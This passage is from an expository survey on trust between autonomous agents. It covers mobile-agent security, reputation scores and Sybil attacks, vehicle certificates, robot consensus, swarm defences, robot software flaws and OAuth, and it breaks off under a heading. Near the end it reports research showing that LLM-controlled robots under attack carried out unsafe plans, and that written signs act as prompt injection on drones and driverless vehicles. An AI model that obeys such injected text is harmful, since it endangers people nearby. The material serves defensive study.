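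Some of this is preventable. The customer can sign the parts of the agent that should never change, such as the number of seats, so that any host can check them. The agent can encrypt each fare it collects with the customer's public key, so that later hosts cannot read it or change it to another meaningful value. But the agent then cannot compare the fares until it returns to the customer. Farmer and colleagues concluded that an agent should make its critical decisions on a neutral computer.

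They considered several other goals impossible in the general case, where hosts may belong to competitors. An agent's owner cannot ensure that a host runs it correctly, runs it to the end or sends it on to the right place. The owner usually cannot check afterwards either, because anyone who knew the right result would not have needed to send the agent. An agent also cannot carry a secret key or a credit card number in usable form. "Someone will peek," they wrote, so they expected agents to make reservations and leave payment to their owners. Since agents carry no keys, no one can reliably tell an agent from its clone.

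NIST's guide to mobile agent security calls an agent "completely susceptible" to the host that runs it, and says most protections for agents therefore aim to detect tampering afterwards. In one method, each host signs its result together with a link to all earlier results and the name of the next host. A host that later alters an old entry breaks the chain, but it can still lie in its own entry. The Jumping Beans system used a cruder method, sending the agent back to a secure central server after every visit.

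### State appraisal and encrypted functions

Farmer, Guttman and Swarup proposed *state appraisal*, also in 1996. The program's author and its owner each write a function that examines the agent's state, and each signs the agent with the function inside. When the agent arrives, the host runs the functions to decide what the agent may do. If the owner's function contains the rule "no more than two seats", an agent that arrives requesting 100 gets no privileges. Less serious irregularities can reduce its privileges instead.

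This check protects an honest host from a corrupted agent, and the agent's owner from being billed for 98 unwanted seats. It catches only changes that someone anticipated. NIST doubted that it would work well in practice, because an agent can be in a very large number of states and subtle attacks are hard to foresee. For example, changing a stored fare from $300 to $340 breaks no sensible rule. The host also runs the check, so a host that profits from the corruption can skip it.

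Two years later, Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin challenged the general belief that a program cannot hide anything from its host without special hardware. Their method, *computing with encrypted functions*, lets the host run a program without understanding it. Suppose the shop's agent visits several couriers and scores each by a secret formula, 3p + m, where p is the price in dollars and m the delivery time in minutes. The method needs an encryption scheme E in which multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the numbers inside:

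E(u) · E(v) = E(u + v), and therefore E(u)ⁿ = E(n·u)

The agent carries only E(3) and E(1). A courier that charges $80 and needs 30 minutes computes E(3)⁸⁰ · E(1)³⁰, which equals E(240 + 30) = E(270). The courier learns neither the weights nor the score, and the shop decrypts the result on its own computer. The same approach works for any polynomial. Sander and Tschudin also described how an agent might sign its output on a hostile host. Their method merges the signing step with the function that computes the output, so that the host cannot detach it and use it to sign something else.

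*Cryptographic security for mobile code* identified the main limit of the approach, which is that only the sender may learn the result. The courier cannot find out from the agent that it has won the order. If the host did receive an answer, it could run the agent repeatedly with different prices until it found the highest one the shop would accept. The paper argues that the host can receive output only if some third party is trusted, and proposes a general-purpose service for this role instead of tamper-proof hardware on every host. Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas inside ordinary processors, are today's version of such hardware. In 2009 Craig Gentry showed how to compute any function on encrypted data. This removed the restriction to polynomials, but the host still could not learn the result. Encrypting the formula also does not prevent a courier from entering 30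 minutes and then taking two hours.

### Trust as a number

An agent that cannot verify a promise can at least consider how the other party has behaved before. Stephen Marsh's doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling in 1994 was an early attempt to turn this into arithmetic. Marsh let agent x calculate its trust in agent y for a particular task α by multiplying three numbers:

T(x, y, α) = U(x, α) · I(x, α) · T(x, y)

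Agent x calculates its trust in agent y for a particular task as U · I · T(x, y), where U is how much x stands to gain from the task, I is how important the task is to x, and T(x, y) is x's general trust in y. Agent x cooperates if this trust exceeds a threshold, which is the perceived risk divided by the sum of y's perceived competence and T(x, y), then multiplied by I. For example, if a shop's agent puts the gain from a delivery at 0.8, its importance at 0.9 and its general trust in the courier at 0.5, its trust for this task is 0.8 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.36. With a risk of 0.4 and a competence of 0.7, the threshold is 0.4 / (0.7 + 0.5) · 0.9 = 0.30, so the shop's agent places the order.

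The formula makes the considerations explicit, but someone has to supply the numbers. It can also give odd results when values are negative. Marsh allowed negative values for distrust and for loss, and two negative factors multiply to a positive, so an agent can end up trusting a party it distrusts with a task that would harm it.

Marsh's agents relied largely on their own experience, which is little use with a stranger. Reputation systems pool the experience of many participants. The best-known algorithm was designed for file-sharing networks, where anonymous users were spreading fake files. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed giving every participant one global score based on its history of uploads. A good rating counts for more if it comes from a participant with a high score, which itself depends on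 others' ratings.

Each agent i first counts its satisfactory dealings with agent j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, which gives s(i, j). It sets negative results to zero and divides by its total, so that its ratings of all the others add up to 1. The result is c(i, j), the share of i's trust that goes to j. The algorithm then updates all scores in rounds:

t′(j) = (1 − a) · Σᵢ c(i, j) · t(i) + a · p(j)

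- t(i) is agent i's current score, and t′(j) is agent j's score after the round. All scores add up to 1.
- Σᵢ means the sum over all agents i that have rated j.
- p(j) is the trust that j receives in advance, before any ratings. Kamvar and colleagues gave it to a few participants known to be reliable, such as a network's founders.
- a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much this advance trust counts.

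The rounds continue until the scores stop changing. To keep participants from editing their own scores, the distributed version has other participants calculate them.

Suppose the shop A and two couriers B and C all trade with one another, with the following net counts of good dealings.

| Rating agent | Net good dealings | Shares of trust |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 with B, 2 with C | 0.75 to B, 0.25 to C |
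| B | 4 with A, 1 with C | 0.8 to A, 0.2 to C |
| C | 3 with A, 3 with B | 0.5 to A, 0.5 to B |

Nobody is known to be reliable in advance, so each agent starts with a score of 1/3 and also has p = 1/3. With a = 0.2, the first round gives:

- t′(A) = 0.8 · (0.8 + 0.5)/3 + 0.2/3 = 0.413
- t′(B) = 0.8 · (0.75 + 0.5)/3 + 0.2/3 = 0.400
- t′(C) = 0.8 · (0.25 + 0.2)/3 + 0.2/3 = 0.187

The scores correctly rank C last. In simulations, Kamvar and colleagues found that choosing partners by these scores greatly reduced the number of fake files, even when malicious participants worked together. But the scores are only relative. They always add up to 1, so someone ranks first even if every participant cheats.

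### Invented participants

Reputation scores are also open to Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. In 2002, John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, participants who meet only through a network cannot establish that two identities belong to different parties, except under unrealistic assumptions.

The argument starts from the premise that a remote party can test only an identity's resources. A market might require every identity to solve a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for a minute. A firm with the computing power of ten ordinary machines can then pass as at most ten participants, provided that everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise the firm can use one machine to pass the test for any number of identities, one after another. If the market instead admits any newcomer that three existing members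 vouch for, a firm that controls three identities can add as many more as it likes.

In the example, courier C can register three invented agents that rate only C, while C gives all its own trust to them. There are now six agents, each starting with 1/6. A's and B's ratings have not changed, but C's score after one round is

t′(C) = 0.8 · (0.25 + 0.2 + 3)/6 + 0.2/6 = 0.493

C has moved from last to first without delivering any more crates. Repeating the rounds until the scores settle gives C 0.403 and A 0.089.

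Much of C's gain comes from the advance trust that the invented agents receive merely for existing. Kamvar and colleagues proposed reserving this trust for participants known to be reliable. The table shows the results when only A receives it.

| Advance trust | Invented agents | A | B | C | Invented agents, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all, after one round | none | 0.413 | 0.400 | 0.187 | – |
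| Equal for all, after one round | three | 0.140 | 0.133 | 0.493 | 0.233 |
| Only A, settled scores | none | 0.490 | 0.356 | 0.155 | – |
| Only A, settled scores | three | 0.325 | 0.195 | 0.267 | 0.214 |

C no longer overtakes A, and it would gain no more from inventing three hundred agents than from inventing three. C still overtakes B, because trust that C would have passed on to A and B now circulates between C and the agents it invented. The protection also depends on somebody having chosen A, which reintroduces a small central authority. It puts newcomers at a disadvantage too, since an honest courier without customers starts with a score of zero, just like a fake one.

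### Why open agent systems stayed rare

Security researchers most often blamed security problems for the failure of mobile agents. Farmer and colleagues cited an IBM report in which Harrison and others regarded security as the main obstacle to adoption. In *A Survey of the Security Issues and the Current Solutions*, Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle examined whether mobile agents could carry out secure electronic transactions, and found that untrusted hosts were apparently the hardest problem to solve. In 2004, Giovanni Vigna, who had worked on protecting mobile agents, published ten reasons for their failure. These included the agents' inability to keep secrets, but also slow performance, difficult debugging and the lack of a common infrastructure and vocabulary.

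These are expert judgements, and nobody tested them against one another. Security cannot fully explain why mobile agents failed to catch on. Farmer and colleagues noted that a large organisation such as the US Department of Defense could ensure that its own hosts were trustworthy, yet mobile agents did not become standard practice inside large organisations either. A more convincing explanation is that most tasks did not require an agent to travel. If the airline agent has to return to a neutral computer to compare fares, an ordinary program on that computer can query both airlines and get the same result without sending its code anywhere, which is how web services came to work.

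Agents that stayed in one place and exchanged messages did not face the malicious host problem in this form, and FIPA's history gives little evidence that missing security held them back. An incomplete security model existed from 1998, but no system reported using it. Developers were building cooperative agents for company networks and had little need for one. The lack of open systems may well have held back security instead, by leaving little demand for it. Vocabulary was probably a greater obstacle, because two FIPA agents could understand each other only if their programmers had agreed beforehand on formal definitions of words such as "delivered".

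### What has returned since 2025

Language models have largely removed the need for a formal vocabulary, although two firms can still mean different things by the same word. Agents from different makers again exchange messages and look one another up in directories, and researchers are again proposing ways to rate them. The agents mostly stay on one host, but they still depend on it. The operator of a rented server, for example, could read the spending limit and keys of a purchasing agent running there.

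*Who is the 'I' in AI?*, a proposal for identifying AI agents, assumes that an attacker can register valid identities and copy models at almost no cost, and lists swarms of fake agents among the threats. It criticises an earlier proposal, the LOKA protocol, for relying on reputation scores, because an agent could earn a high score and then secretly replace its model with a malicious one. People can also exploit a good reputation, but an agent can change its behaviour completely between two orders while keeping the same key.

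The proposed alternative, called ABCD, is an identity scheme on which a reputation system could be built. It ties each agent to four things:

- a hash of its model
- a record of how it normally behaves
- a cryptographic key
- a human who has delegated limited authority to it and answers for what it does

Swapping an agent's model should noticeably change its behaviour, even if the body that certified the agent has been deceived. The link to a human is most relevant to Sybil attacks, because if courier C's three invented agents all trace back to the same owner, a market can count their ratings as one.

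This works only if the owners are real and distinct. The scheme relies on existing systems to identify people, including ordinary online logins and identifiers that people create for themselves. One person can often obtain many of these, so Douceur's result applies to owners as well as agents. Someone must still check that two accounts belong to two people. The scheme also avoids trusted execution environments so that it can run on as many machines as possible. An agent's key is therefore only as safe as the computer that holds it, as Farmer and colleagues found in 1996.

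## Vehicles and robots that act on each other's messages, 2005 to 2026

As mobile agents fell out of favour, researchers and car makers began working on connected cars, which also have to act on messages from unknown senders. These cars broadcast their position and speed so that nearby cars can warn their drivers of a collision. In 2005 Raya and Hubaux proposed in *The Security of Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* that cars sign these messages and change their keys often, so that nobody could follow a car by its signatures. But someone must also be able to exclude a car that sends false warnings, which requires tracing its messages to one sender.

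### Signed messages without a name

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a design that tries to meet both demands. A partnership of car makers developed it with the US Department of Transportation. Each car signs and sends a message up to ten times a second with the time and its position, speed and recent path. A receiving car verifies the signature and decides whether to warn its driver. In 2017 the department proposed requiring the equipment in new light vehicles, but withdrew the proposal in 2023.

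If a car had only one certificate, anyone with a few roadside receivers could follow it. The design therefore gives each car many *pseudonym certificates*, which confirm that the sender is an enrolled vehicle without identifying it. The car switches between them, for example every five minutes. According to *Performance Analysis of Security Certificate Management System in Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X)* (2023), the 2022 edition of the technical standard renamed pseudonym certificates to authorization certificates.

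In an earlier field trial, each certificate was valid for one particular five-minute period. A car needed 105,120 of them a year and would have left more than 95% unused, since the average American commutes for less than an hour a day. Brecht and colleagues instead chose certificates that last a week, with at least 20 valid at the same time and a supply for one to three years. Supplying 300 million vehicles would take about 300 billion certificates a year. The largest comparable system they knew of, for payment cards, issued fewer than ten billion.

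A car gets its certificates in five steps:

1. *Enrolment.* At the start of its life, in a secure setting, the car receives the certificates of the authorities it should trust. It also receives an enrolment certificate, which serves as its passport within the credential system.
2. *Request.* The car signs a request with its enrolment certificate and sends it through a proxy that hides its network address.
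3. *Mixing.* A registration authority checks the request and splits it into many requests for single certificates. It shuffles these with requests from other cars, 10,000 at a time or a day's worth, and passes them on.
4. *Issue.* A certificate authority signs each pseudonym certificate and encrypts it so that only the car can read it.
5. *Delivery.* The registration authority bundles the encrypted certificates by week, and the car downloads them when it has a connection.

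Every certificate needs its own key pair, but the car sends only one public key in its request. A method called butterfly key expansion generates the rest. It uses a fixed point G on an elliptic curve, where anyone can multiply G by a number, but nobody can in practice work out the number from the result. The car picks a secret number a and sends A = aG, together with a function f. For certificate i, the registration authority computes A + f(i)G. The certificate authority then adds a random number c(i) of its own, so the public key in the certificate is

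A + f(i)G + c(i)G

The matching secret key is a + f(i) + c(i), which only the car can compute because only it has a. The registration authority cannot recognise the finished key because it does not have c(i), and the shuffling keeps the certificate authority from seeing which keys belong to the same car.

| Organisation | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Location proxy | The car's network address | The encrypted request |
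| Registration authority | Which enrolled car is asking | The finished certificates |
| Certificate authority | Each finished certificate | Which car receives it |
| Two linkage authorities | One secret number each for every certificate | The other authority's number |

Separate organisations must run these parts, and at least two of them would have to collude to track a car. The protection covers only the credentials, so somebody who records all of a car's messages can still reconstruct its route. Brecht and colleagues did not address tracking by the physical characteristics of the car's radio.

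### Reporting and excluding a car

Brecht and colleagues give the example of a car that deliberately reports its position as three metres to the left of where it really is. The false position is in the oncoming lane and sets off warnings in the cars there. The car's signatures are valid, so the other cars have to detect the false position in some other way.

A car that detects something suspicious stores the messages and sends them in an encrypted report to a *misbehaviour authority*. The registration authority shuffles the reports on the way so that nobody can use them to reconstruct the reporting cars' routes. If several reports might concern the same car, the misbehaviour authority obtains the encrypted numbers behind the certificates and asks one linkage authority whether they belong to the same car, which the linkage authority need only answer with yes or no.

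If the misbehaviour authority decides to exclude the car, the registration authority blocks the car's enrolment certificate without revealing which one it is. The car then gets no new certificates, but it may still hold a supply for three years, or 3,120 certificates at 20 a week. The linkage authorities make it possible to cancel these with a single entry on a revocation list. For each car, each of the two starts with a random secret seed and hashes it once a week:

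s(i) = H(s(i − 1))

Each linkage authority uses its seed for week i to derive one number for every certificate valid that week. The certificate authority combines the two numbers into a *linkage value*, which it writes into the certificate. To exclude the car from week i onwards, the misbehaviour authority publishes both seeds for that week. Every other car can then calculate the excluded car's linkage values for that week and all later ones. The car's earlier journeys remain private because nobody can run the hash backwards. A list of 10,000 excluded cars takes about 400 KB.

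The whole procedure depends on detecting misbehaviour, but Brecht and colleagues left the detection methods to other projects. They thought the greatest risk was that drivers would switch the system off after too many false warnings. They argued that an attack could not make collisions more likely than they would be without the system, because the messages only produced warnings and could not control the car. This argument does not apply to a delivery robot that brakes or swerves because of a message.

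Because a car's 20 certificates are valid at the same time, one hacked car can also pose as 20 cars, which is called a Sybil attack. *SECMACE* (2017) describes an alternative in which a car's certificates never overlap in time and secure hardware signs with only one key at any moment. The car then needs a certificate for every period, whether it drives or not, which is the waste that Brecht and colleagues wanted to avoid.

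The design also had to address a problem like the one Lowe found in the Needham-Schroeder protocol. A dishonest participant could obtain a certificate for someone else's public key, attach it to a message signed by that key's owner, and pass the message off as its own. Senders therefore sign a hash of the message and their certificate together, which ties the message to its sender, as Lowe's repair did.

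### Agreement by discarding extremes

Robots that work as a team often have to settle on a common number, such as a speed or a temperature. The Byzantine generals' procedure needs a great many messages in a large group. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a simpler rule called W-MSR, for which a robot only has to hear its neighbours. It assumes that no honest robot has more than F liars among its neighbours. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) sets out the rule for each round:

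1. The robot collects its neighbours' values.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are F or fewer. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own and takes the result as its new value.

Suppose five robots in a cold store must agree on the air temperature, and all can hear one another. A, B, C and D measure 2, 3, 4 and 5 °C. E lies, reporting 20 °C to A and B and −10 °C to C and D. With F = 1 and equal weights, the first round goes as follows.

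| Robot | Own value | Receives | Discards | New value | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3, 4, 5, 20 | 20 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| B | 3 | 2, 4, 5, 20 | 2, 20 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| C | 4 | 2, 3, 5, −10 | 5, −10 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| D | 5 | 2, 3, 4, −10 | −10 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

The honest robots' values were 3 degrees apart and are now 1 degree apart. Plain averaging would have left them 6 degrees apart and all outside the range the honest robots had measured. B and C each discarded an honest value too, because the rule removes extreme values whether they are honest or false.

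Further rounds bring the honest robots to a common value, which is always between their lowest and highest first readings. A dishonest robot can still move the result within that range. If E reports 5 °C to everyone in every round, the others settle at about 4.08 °C, although their own readings average 3.5 °C. This modest lie has more effect than the extreme one in the table, because it moves the result above the shop's 4 °C limit for the fish.

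The rule works only if the network has enough links in the right places. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, call a network *r-robust* if, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside its group. Agreement is guaranteed if the network is (2F + 1)-robust, which means 3-robust for one liar. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) adds that some 2F-robust networks fail, so this general condition cannot be lowered even by one. A network of n robots that all hear each other is n/2-robust, rounded up, according to *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025), and no network of the same size is more robust. Meeting the condition for one liar therefore takes at least five robots.

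Robots that discard outlying values can fail to agree even in a well-connected network. Zhang and colleagues describe a network of two equal groups in which every robot hears its whole group and one robot from the other group. With ten robots, splitting the network would require removing five of them. But if one group measures 3 °C and the other 6 °C, every robot discards the one value that differs from its own, and the groups never agree, even though no robot sends false values. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) describes a similar failure in sparse networks, where robots can have so few neighbours that they discard every value they receive.

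It is also hard to check whether a given network is robust enough. Zhang and colleagues proved that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly for every large network. But they also found that large networks with random links generally become robust at about the same density as they become well connected. Robots that move in and out of radio range may not stay robust or well connected for long.

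### Tokens for honest readings

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, worked with robots that were out of contact most of the time. Eight small robots in a 3.6 m² arena were each connected to an average of 0.24 others. With 24 robots, the average was 0.91. The robots therefore each kept a copy of a shared ledger, called a *blockchain*, and reconciled their copies when they met. A program on the ledger, called a smart contract, processed their reports.

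The robots had to estimate what share of the floor tiles was white. The correct answer was 25%, and the Byzantine robots always reported 0%. The contract worked as follows:

- All robots received some tokens as a basic income, at longer and longer intervals.
- A robot had to deposit tokens to submit an estimate.
- The contract rejected estimates that were too far from the swarm's current one.
- Robots whose estimates it accepted earned a reward. The others lost their deposits and eventually ran out of tokens.

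Strobel and colleagues ran each setting five times with real robots and 20 times in simulation. With 9 Byzantine robots out of 24, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. When a quarter of the robots reported false readings, a plain average of all readings was off by more than 6.5 points. The method also worked in simulations with 120 robots, which took less than twice as long to agree as eight robots did. Some honest robots were left with few tokens because their estimates early in a run were inaccurate.

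Nine out of 24 robots is more than the one third that the Byzantine generals' bound allows, but those nine only gave false reports about the tiles and did not attack the ledger. They also used a simple strategy, and the swarm's membership was fixed. Strobel and colleagues acknowledged that robots with smarter strategies could get around the contract.

In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) showed how dishonest robots can manipulate a contract's estimate. The contract's rules are public, and it accepts any value within 10 percentage points of the current estimate. In simulations, robots that always reported 9 points below the estimate had their values accepted and gradually moved it towards zero. The contract also failed when half of the original swarm was Byzantine and only honest robots joined later, because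 the Byzantine robots had already moved the estimate so far that the contract rejected the newcomers' correct readings as outliers.

Zakir and colleagues let the robots vote on which members to expel from the swarm. Each robot judges the others by its own method, which it does not reveal, and submits a list of suspects. A robot that appears on at least half of the lists is expelled. Newcomers may vote only after they have contributed a certain number of valid estimates. Requiring ten estimates gave better results than requiring one, and fewer honest robots were expelled. In an experiment that started with Byzantine robots already in the swarm and lying subtly, about a third of the members were still Byzantine afterwards.

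In this experiment the white tiles lay in two corners of the arena, so honest robots could disagree because they had driven over different parts of the floor. This made them harder to distinguish from dishonest ones. New robots could join only when others left. This rule limited Sybil attacks by slowing them down, but it does not establish that two robots have different owners.

### Invented robots and their radio signals

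Douceur's result about Sybil attacks applies to participants who meet only through a network. Robots also share a physical space, and each radio signal comes from a location in that space. Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2017) used the physical origin of signals in *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks* to detect invented robots without distributing keys.

A flying robot turns on the spot while it receives messages and measures how strongly each signal arrives from every direction. A signal may arrive both directly and by reflection from walls, which gives each transmitter a distinctive pattern. If one robot claims to be seven, all seven identities have nearly the same pattern. The method compares the patterns, gives each identity a score between 0 and 1, and treats identities that score below 0.5 as fake.

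Gil and colleagues tested the method indoors with two flying robots and ten ground robots, and compared it with an older one that uses only signal strength.

| Behaviour of the attacker | Fakes detected, direction method | Real robots wrongly flagged | Fakes detected, signal strength | Real robots wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moves | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
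| Varies its transmission power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

In one test, a flying robot had to deliver to two real customers while an attacker reported six false locations. A robot that visited every reported location would have flown 41.78 m on average. With the direction method it flew 12.05 m, close to the 10.91 m it needed for the real customers alone. In another, two flying robots had to position themselves close to the robots they served. False identities drew them an average of 3.77 m away from the best positions, and the direction method reduced this to 2 cm.

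The method works less well in open spaces without reflections. It also cannot distinguish an attacker from an honest robot when the two are within about 3 degrees of each other as seen from the receiver. The tests assumed that each attacker had only one antenna. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) notes that such guarantees can only be probabilistic, because radio signals are always noisy. In *Crowd Vetting* (2020), robots share their judgements about whom to trust before they decide, so one robot's bad measurement has less effect. These methods do not help against a firm that buys fifty real robots. The radio measurements may also identify a particular car, whatever pseudonym it uses.

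### Proof of a step in a mission

A captured robot can reveal what the whole swarm is trying to do. Castelló Ferrer, Hardjono and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Secure and secret cooperation in robot swarms* by giving the robots only hashes of their instructions. Each step combines an observation with an action, such as "red cell" and "carry to the centre". The operator hashes the two separately, then hashes the results together. The operator then builds a *Merkle tree* from the hashes of all the steps, repeatedly combining pairs of hashes into one until a single hash, the root, remains.

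When a robot sees a red cell, it tries its possible actions and checks whether any combination gives the hash of the next step. If one does, it carries out the action. It can then prove to other robots that it has found the right combination. With four steps, whose hashes are h1 to h4, the proof for step 1 consists of the two hashes that make up h1, together with h2 and H(h3, h4). The other robot calculates

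H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4))

and compares the result with the root, which every robot has stored.

Castelló Ferrer and colleagues tested two missions in simulation and with real robots. In one, up to 16 robots collected colours in a secret order. In the other, 16 to 28 robots formed a maze by parking on the right squares. The robots completed both missions without having the plan, and 28 robots exchanged only about 70 KB in total to form the maze. To test larger missions, the researchers calculated the requirements for a LEGO model with 7,541 pieces. Its Merkle tree took up 235 KB, and the robots' small computers could generate it in 0.35 seconds.

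The secrecy seems weaker than the paper suggests when there are few possible observations and actions. A robot finds the right step by trying combinations, and someone who captured it and knew the possible colours could do the same. The operator must also plan the whole sequence in advance, so the swarm cannot easily adapt to a blocked door.

A more serious limitation, which Castelló Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge, is that a robot can generate a valid proof without carrying out the action. The proof shows only that the robot found the right combination. They suggested adding the location to each step or having other robots check the work. Adding the location makes it harder to produce a proof from elsewhere, but the robot supplies the location itself and could supply a false one.

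### What robot software leaves open

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), free software through which a robot's camera, planning program and motors exchange messages on named channels called topics. In *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018), DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues searched every standard internet address for ROS and found robots whose sensors and motors anyone could access. With permission from a research group at another US university, they read the camera on the group's robot and moved the robot remotely.

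ROS 2, the successor, can prevent this. It usually sends messages using a standard called the Data Distribution Service (DDS), which has optional security functions. Each program can have its own certificate, a signed file can list the topics on which it may send or receive, and the software can encrypt the messages. A temperature program might have permission to publish readings but not to open the lid. These functions are off by default. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that teams often do without them because configuring them and managing certificates takes so much work. *SROS2* (2022) presents tools meant to make them easier to use.

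The 2026 survey also cites work by the security firm Alias Robotics, which found about 15 significant vulnerabilities in DDS software and more than 643 DDS services open to the internet in 34 countries. Not all of these services belong to robots, since other industrial systems also use DDS, so the count does not measure how many machines an outsider could move.

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in several models from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, including four-legged and humanoid robots. The robots accepted Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth and protected this connection with encryption keys that were the same in every robot. As a result, an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then take over others nearby. Later that month Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems.

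A key that every robot shares cannot identify which robot or person sent a message. Once the key becomes public, it no longer keeps strangers out, and the manufacturer has to update every machine. In the vehicle system, a thief who extracts one car's keys can misuse only that car's certificates, and the authorities can cancel them without affecting anyone else.

### Language models that direct machines

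The robots in the swarm experiments followed fixed programs. *The Internet of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) describes a hypothetical factory where AI agents make more of the decisions. A planning agent draws up the schedule, robotic agents machine and assemble the parts, inspection agents check the quality, and transport agents move materials between workstations. No single agent controls the whole process.

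Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, tested single robots controlled by a language model and found that, under attack, the robots carried out unsafe plans 92% of the time. The team's safeguard, RoboGuard, reduced this to less than 3%. RoboGuard uses a second language model, which the attacker's instructions do not reach, to apply general safety rules to the robot's surroundings and write them in formal logic. Conventional software then changes any plan that violates these rules. Because the rules refer to the robot's map of its surroundings, they protect a person in the robot's path only if the map shows that person.

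An attacker may not need access to the robot's network. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) showed that written signs could change the decisions of drones and driverless vehicles that use models that process both images and text. Encryption and digital signatures between the camera and the model cannot stop this kind of prompt injection, because the camera works properly and nobody has altered its data.

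In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and production lines. The agencies advise operators to consider first whether they need AI for a task, to test it before they rely on it, and to keep people responsible for its decisions. They say equipment should be able to keep running safely, or stop, if the AI fails. They advise against using language models to make safety decisions, and recommend designs that send data out of the control network for analysis without giving the AI permanent access back into it.

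In the courier's robot, a language model could then plan the route and talk to customers, while simple, separate software stopped the wheels when something was in the way. This separation limits the harm a misled model can do to people nearby. It protects the fish less, because a model that accepts a false temperature reading can deliver a spoiled crate without breaking any safety rule.

### Authentic messages that are false

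A sensor reading can be false even when its signature is valid and the sensor works. If a car receives false satellite navigation signals, it signs and broadcasts the wrong position. The courier could put the robot's thermometer next to the cooling vent, where it would always show 2 °C. Secure hardware still protects the key in both cases, and attestation would still confirm that the robot is running the right software.

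The receiver therefore has to compare the reading with other evidence. It can check the reading against physical limits. A car that seems to jump a kilometre in a second is reporting a wrong position, but the three-metre shift in Brecht and colleagues' example passes this test. Another car might notice the shift with its own camera or radar if nothing blocks the view.

If the receiver has no sensor of its own nearby, it can compare reports from several others. W-MSR, the token contract and the vote all do this in some form, and all work best when the honest readings are close together, which they often aren't in physical space. In the cold store, robot D may have measured 5 °C because it stood by the door. Its reading would then be correct, and a crate next to the robot would be too warm, even if the five robots agreed on 3.5 °C for the store as a whole.

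Such comparisons also require independent sources. Five thermometers in the courier's robot provide no more evidence than one if the courier can tamper with all of them. The shop could put its own recorder in the crate, but the courier might then suspect the shop of warming the recorder to get a refund. Unclonable functions, which identify a chip by tiny irregularities from its manufacture, could show both firms which recorder produced a reading, but not whether the recorder was next to the fish or in a refrigerator.

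## Access standards and how they were fitted to AI agents, 2012 to 2026

A connected car gets its certificates from one system, for one purpose, but the shop's purchasing agent has to use services that belong to several firms, such as a courier's booking system and a cold store's stock list, and each firm decides for itself who may do what. Websites had a similar problem in the 2000s, when people wanted one site to use their account on another. Many users gave the first site their password for the second. The first site could then do everything the user could, and the user could stop it only by changing the password. In 2012 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued OAuth 2.0. This standard lets a user grant limited access without sharing a password, and many proposals for controlling AI agents build on it.

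### One booking through OAuth 2.0

Suppose the shop's owner has an account with the courier and wants the purchasing agent to book deliveries on it. The courier runs an *authorization server*, which issues tokens, and a booking service, which accepts them.

1. *Request.* The agent opens the courier's approval page in the owner's browser. The request contains the agent's identifier, the permission it wants, an address for the reply, and the hash of a random string that the agent has just generated.
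2. *Approval.* The owner logs in on the courier's page and approves the request. The agent never sees the password.
3. *Code.* The authorization server sends the browser to the reply address with a code that works once.
4. *Token.* The agent sends the code and the random string directly to the authorization server and authenticates itself. The server hashes the string and compares the result with the hash from step 1, so somebody who intercepted only the code cannot use it. The server then returns an access token.
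5. *Booking.* The agent sends its order to the booking service together with the token.
6. *Check.* The booking service verifies the token and makes the booking.

Access tokens often have a standard format with named fields.

| Field | Meaning | In the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| iss | Who issued the token | The courier's authorization server |
| sub | On whose authority | The shop's owner |
| client_id | Which software is asking | The purchasing agent |
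| aud | Which service should accept it | The booking service |
| scope | What it permits | Book deliveries |
| exp | When it expires | 18:00 today |

The booking service can check the authorization server's signature on such a token without contacting the server. This is fast, but if the owner withdraws the permission at noon, the token still works until six. The booking service can instead ask the server about the token each time, which is called introspection, and learn of the withdrawal immediately.

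A permission such as "book deliveries" cannot include the owner's $100 limit. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (2023) added structured fields for details such as an amount or an account. But the courier's servers would enforce the limit, and the courier gains from a higher price. OAuth protects an account from software that requests access to it, and relies on the firm running the account to be honest. So the shop also needs a limit that the courier does not control, such as one set at the shop's bank.

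### Tying a token to a key

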